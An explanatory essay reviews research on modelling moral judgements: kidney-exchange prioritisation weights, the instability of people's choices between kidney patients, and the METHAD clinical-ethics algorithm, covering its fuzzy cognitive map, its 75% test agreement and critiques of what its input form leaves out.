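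Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The ordinary algorithm and the adapted one both matched about 62% of pairs. The ordinary one treated all eight profiles alike, while the adapted one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, for example because the patient has blood type O. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed, because the order of the profiles stayed the same.

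They call the work a proof of concept and do not advocate using these weights in a real exchange. Age would need more than two values, and patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should have a say. Whoever sets the priorities should also be able to ask an expert how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects.

### The same question on another day

Participants in the kidney survey saw each pair of patients once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used different patient features.

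Individuals almost never changed their answers about a pair of patients when nearly everyone agreed, but did so more often when people disagreed. In one disputed pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependant, had waited seven years and would be able to work more hours. Patient A received 63% of the choices. On average, participants departed from their own more frequent answer on this pair 14% of the time. For the other disputed pairs, the rate was between 10% and 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study answered all six repeated pairs consistently.

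These rates understate how often two answers conflict. Someone who chooses patient A 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Boerstler and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgement when asked again.

The tests of reworded Reddit posts left open how consistent people's judgements are. These figures partly answer that question by showing that people too give different answers to difficult cases when only the order of the information changes. But choosing between two kidney patients is a different task from assigning blame in a quarrel, and the researchers picked these pairs because they expected disagreement. The rates therefore do not show whether people or language models are more consistent.

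Unstable answers are a problem for any model with fixed weights, but their seriousness depends on their cause. A person's weights may stay the same while her answers are partly random, as in the logistic model. If she assigns patient A a utility 1.8 higher than patient B's, she chooses A with probability 0.86 on any day. Asking her more questions would then gradually reveal her weights. Alternatively, the weights themselves may change, so that she cares more about waiting time on Monday and more about years of life on Thursday. No single set of weights would then describe her on both days, and a developer who wanted to follow her moral views would have to decide which day's views to use.

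Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in how people decide by fitting a separate model to each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of a simulated judge who applied the same rules every time agreed on about 89%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide. However, the simulated judge never answered at random. Models of a person with constant weights and some randomness would also agree on less than 89% of pairs, so the comparison does not distinguish a change in how people decide from randomness in their answers.

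Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, and the researchers find it surprising that models of the same person from different sessions agreed only slightly more often. This may be partly because they used all of each person's sessions to fit the models that compared different people, but only one session for each model that compared a person with themselves. A model fitted to fewer answers is less reliable, which lowers the agreement between one person's sessions.

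Instability was greatest when a participant's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. This creates two problems for developers. Close cases are the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, but they also produce the least reliable answers. In addition, only the order of the profiles mattered in the kidney exchange simulations, and that order is uncertain when two scores are close.

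One reply is to average many people's answers so that random changes cancel out. This works well for clear majorities but not for near-ties. In one disputed pair, patient A received 52.9% of the choices, and a few changed answers could have reversed the result. Averaging also doesn't help a tool meant to follow one doctor's values. Another reply is to model indecision. If a person is indifferent between two patients, her changing answers are consistent with stable values, and a model could report a tie instead of a preference she doesn't have. But someone still has to decide who gets the kidney, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent to that decision.

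The data give little support to a third hope, that people would become more consistent if they reflected. For the disputed pairs in the second study, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds against 6. This does not show that thinking makes people less consistent, because difficult cases probably cause both hesitation and inconsistency, and eight seconds is too short for much reflection. The inconsistent answers were not mostly accidental, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to let some people discuss their reasons and then see whether their answers were more stable a week later than those of people who had not.

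### An adviser for clinical ethics

When doctors, patients and relatives disagree about treatment, they can ask a clinical ethics committee for advice. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, an algorithm that imitates such advice. It returns a number between 0 (strongly against a treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour), and the researchers count 0.5 or more as a recommendation to treat.

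Meier and his colleagues based METHAD on the principles of biomedical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in 1979. Beneficence requires doctors to promote the patient's welfare, non-maleficence forbids them to inflict harm, and respect for autonomy requires them to act on the patient's own choices and values. Like Ross's basic duties, these principles can outweigh one another. Meier and his colleagues left out the fourth principle, justice in distributing medical resources, because views on fair distribution differ between countries. METHAD therefore cannot assess whether a treatment costs too much and, unlike the kidney model, cannot choose which of two patients should receive it.

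A user describes the case by setting up to 20 values. For beneficence, these include how much the treatment could lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, and how probable each effect is. Similar values cover harm and the patient's willingness to take risks. For autonomy, the user enters whether the patient is an adult and how capable she is of deciding, on a four-level scale. If she cannot decide, the user enters how well any written instructions fit the situation, or how much a relative knows about her wishes.

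METHAD then calculates its recommendation with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 links with positive or negative weights. Some nodes stand for facts of the case and others for the principles. At each step, an S-shaped function converts the weighted sum of the values of the nodes that influence a given node into a new value for that node, between 0 and 1. The steps repeat until the values stop changing.

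In this invented example of an update, a competent adult refuses a life-saving treatment, and three nodes influence the recommendation. A high value for non-maleficence means the treatment would do little harm. The third node, which represents following the patient's refusal, starts with a low value because information about her competence has to pass through the autonomy node first.

| Node | Weight | Early value | Early product | Later value | Later product |
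|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Non-maleficence | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Follow the refusal | −4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −3.6 |
| Sum | | | 2.2 | | −1.0 |
| Recommendation | | | 0.90 | | 0.27 |

The logistic function turns the sum of 2.2 into 0.90, so the map at first favours treatment. Once the refusal has its full effect, the sum falls to −1.0 and the recommendation to 0.27. Meier and colleagues plot a similar case, in which the recommendation also spikes early in favour of treatment and then drops.

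The researchers chose which links the map should have and used a genetic algorithm to find the weights. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, keeps those that produce recommendations closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them into new sets and occasionally makes random changes. Unlike the individual units of a large language model, every node has a name, so an ethicist can inspect the finished map and object if, say, the patient's competence hardly affects autonomy.

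### Agreement on 69 published cases

METHAD's training cases came from published collections of problems in medical ethics. Meier and colleagues rejected court rulings because what is legal may not be ethical, and public surveys because they cannot include enough detail about each patient. They coded 69 cases and recorded whether the source recommended the treatment. If the source gave no answer, their own ethics team specified what a committee would most likely decide, so some of the answers METHAD learned to match are the team's predictions rather than real committee decisions.

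The researchers had few cases, so they added copies with a single value changed. METHAD had learned from most of its cases that a treatment with large benefits and small risks should go ahead, so it gave too little weight to refusals by competent patients, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. Its recommendations in these cases were between 0.3 and 0.6 too high. The researchers reduced this error by adding more altered copies, in which the patient's autonomy decided the outcome.

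The researchers trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and compared its recommendations on the remaining third with the recorded answers. They did this three times, so that every case was in a test set once, and trained ten maps each time. METHAD agreed with the recorded answers in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases.

| Kind of case | Cases | Agreement in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
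| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Most of these groups are too small to show reliably which kinds of case METHAD handles best. Its best result is on refusals, where the researchers had already found and fixed a weakness. The overall figure is also uncertain, because with only 69 cases chance could easily move it ten percentage points either way. The drop from 92% to 75% is unsurprising, because the algorithm had to find 54 weights from only 46 cases (two thirds of the 69), though the altered copies helped. Judging the 75% also requires knowing how often people agree on such cases, which limits the achievable score, and how a program that always gave the more common answer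 would score.

In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) calls 75% a good result for a pilot study but says that clinical use would require much closer agreement. He concludes that real ethical decisions are "best left to humans for the time being" and sees a use for such systems in teaching.

### What the form leaves out

Meier, Hein and colleagues list more than twenty published responses to METHAD on the project page. One of these, *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022), compares the system with the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. In the abstract of their reply, available on PhilArchive, Meier and his colleagues divide the commentaries into criticisms of how they developed METHAD and doubts about whether anyone should use such a system.

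The most obvious problem with the design is that 20 values cannot capture everything that matters about a case. Suppose Mrs Lund, who is 78, declines dialysis. The form records that she is an adult, is fully competent and prefers a good life to a long one. It has no place to record that she is declining because she thinks her daughter would have to give up work to drive her to the hospital. The hospital could easily arrange transport, and Mrs Lund might then accept.

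Meier and colleagues discuss the danger that their form leaves out relevant variables. They describe the form as a compromise, since a longer one would take up the time a computer is supposed to save, and a shorter one would lead to advice too general to be useful. They found the same 20 considerations again and again in discussions of cases, but accept that only larger trials can show whether special circumstances require more. Developers can add nodes to the map, but the algorithm then needs cases from which to learn the new weights, and transport to dialysis may never come up in enough of them.

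A second objection is that METHAD takes the patient's preference as a fixed input and does not talk to anyone. A nurse who asked Mrs Lund why she was refusing would learn about her daughter, and the conversation might change what Mrs Lund wants. An ethics committee can do the same with a family. METHAD's makers designed the form so that patients can fill it in with staff, which gives them a chance to talk, but nothing in the program prompts anyone to ask for reasons. METHAD can also only advise for or against a treatment, so it cannot suggest offering Mrs Lund a lift, which is the best advice in her case.

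Meier and colleagues concede much of this. They ask whether doctors could ever give up the bond with their patients in ethical decisions, and they accept that some problems better suit other approaches, such as narrative ethics, which starts from the patient's own story. They argue that METHAD should for now support human judgement, not replace it, and that people must be able to override its advice. They also suggest uses where less is at stake, such as informal guidance in cases that nobody would take to a committee. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a machine will make the decision, but it does not remove the problem of missing facts, since the user who most needs advice may also be the least likely to notice what the form has left out.

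Chatbots can converse, and Meier thinks an ideal adviser would combine a definite numerical judgement with reasons in words. But he warns that a chatbot's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. In a 2023 test he discusses, ChatGPT was given the case of a woman in labour who refused a caesarean section, and it treated overriding her refusal for her own sake as ethically equivalent to overriding it for the baby's. METHAD had also handled refusals by competent patients poorly, although the two systems work quite differently. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and Meier notes that one model's faults need not recur in its successors.

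### Real cases that experts have already written up

Published clinical cases have some advantages over experimental vignettes. Philosophers designed the trolley cases to isolate one difference, whereas people bring a case to an ethics committee because they do not know what to do. Clinical cases also combine considerations as they occur in hospitals, where a frail patient is often also confused and has a worried family. A model that weighs competence correctly only when everything else is equal would soon fail on such cases.

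Casebook cases, like vignettes, hardly test moral sensitivity, because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts. Editors also choose cases that teach something. IEAI, the Munich institute that funded the project, explains in *METHAD* that the project uses situations for which people share an understanding of what is permissible. This makes the algorithm easier to score but leaves out the disputes for which a hospital would most want advice.

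The coding of the cases may also have inflated METHAD's agreement with the ethicists. Meier and his colleagues turned each written case into numbers and entered the recommended answer at the same time. Many of the numbers, such as the rating of how good a patient's life would be after treatment, require interpretation. Someone who knows that the ethicists recommended stopping treatment may unintentionally rate that life a little lower, which makes METHAD more likely to match their recommendation. The researchers could check for this by giving the cases to coders who have not seen the answers.

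Even perfect agreement on past cases would not show that a system improves decisions when people use it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a program in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more cases than the human dispatchers, and faster. In a later randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who worked alone. Nobody has established why, but Hildt thinks the dispatchers may have disregarded the program because it raised false alarms and gave no explanations.
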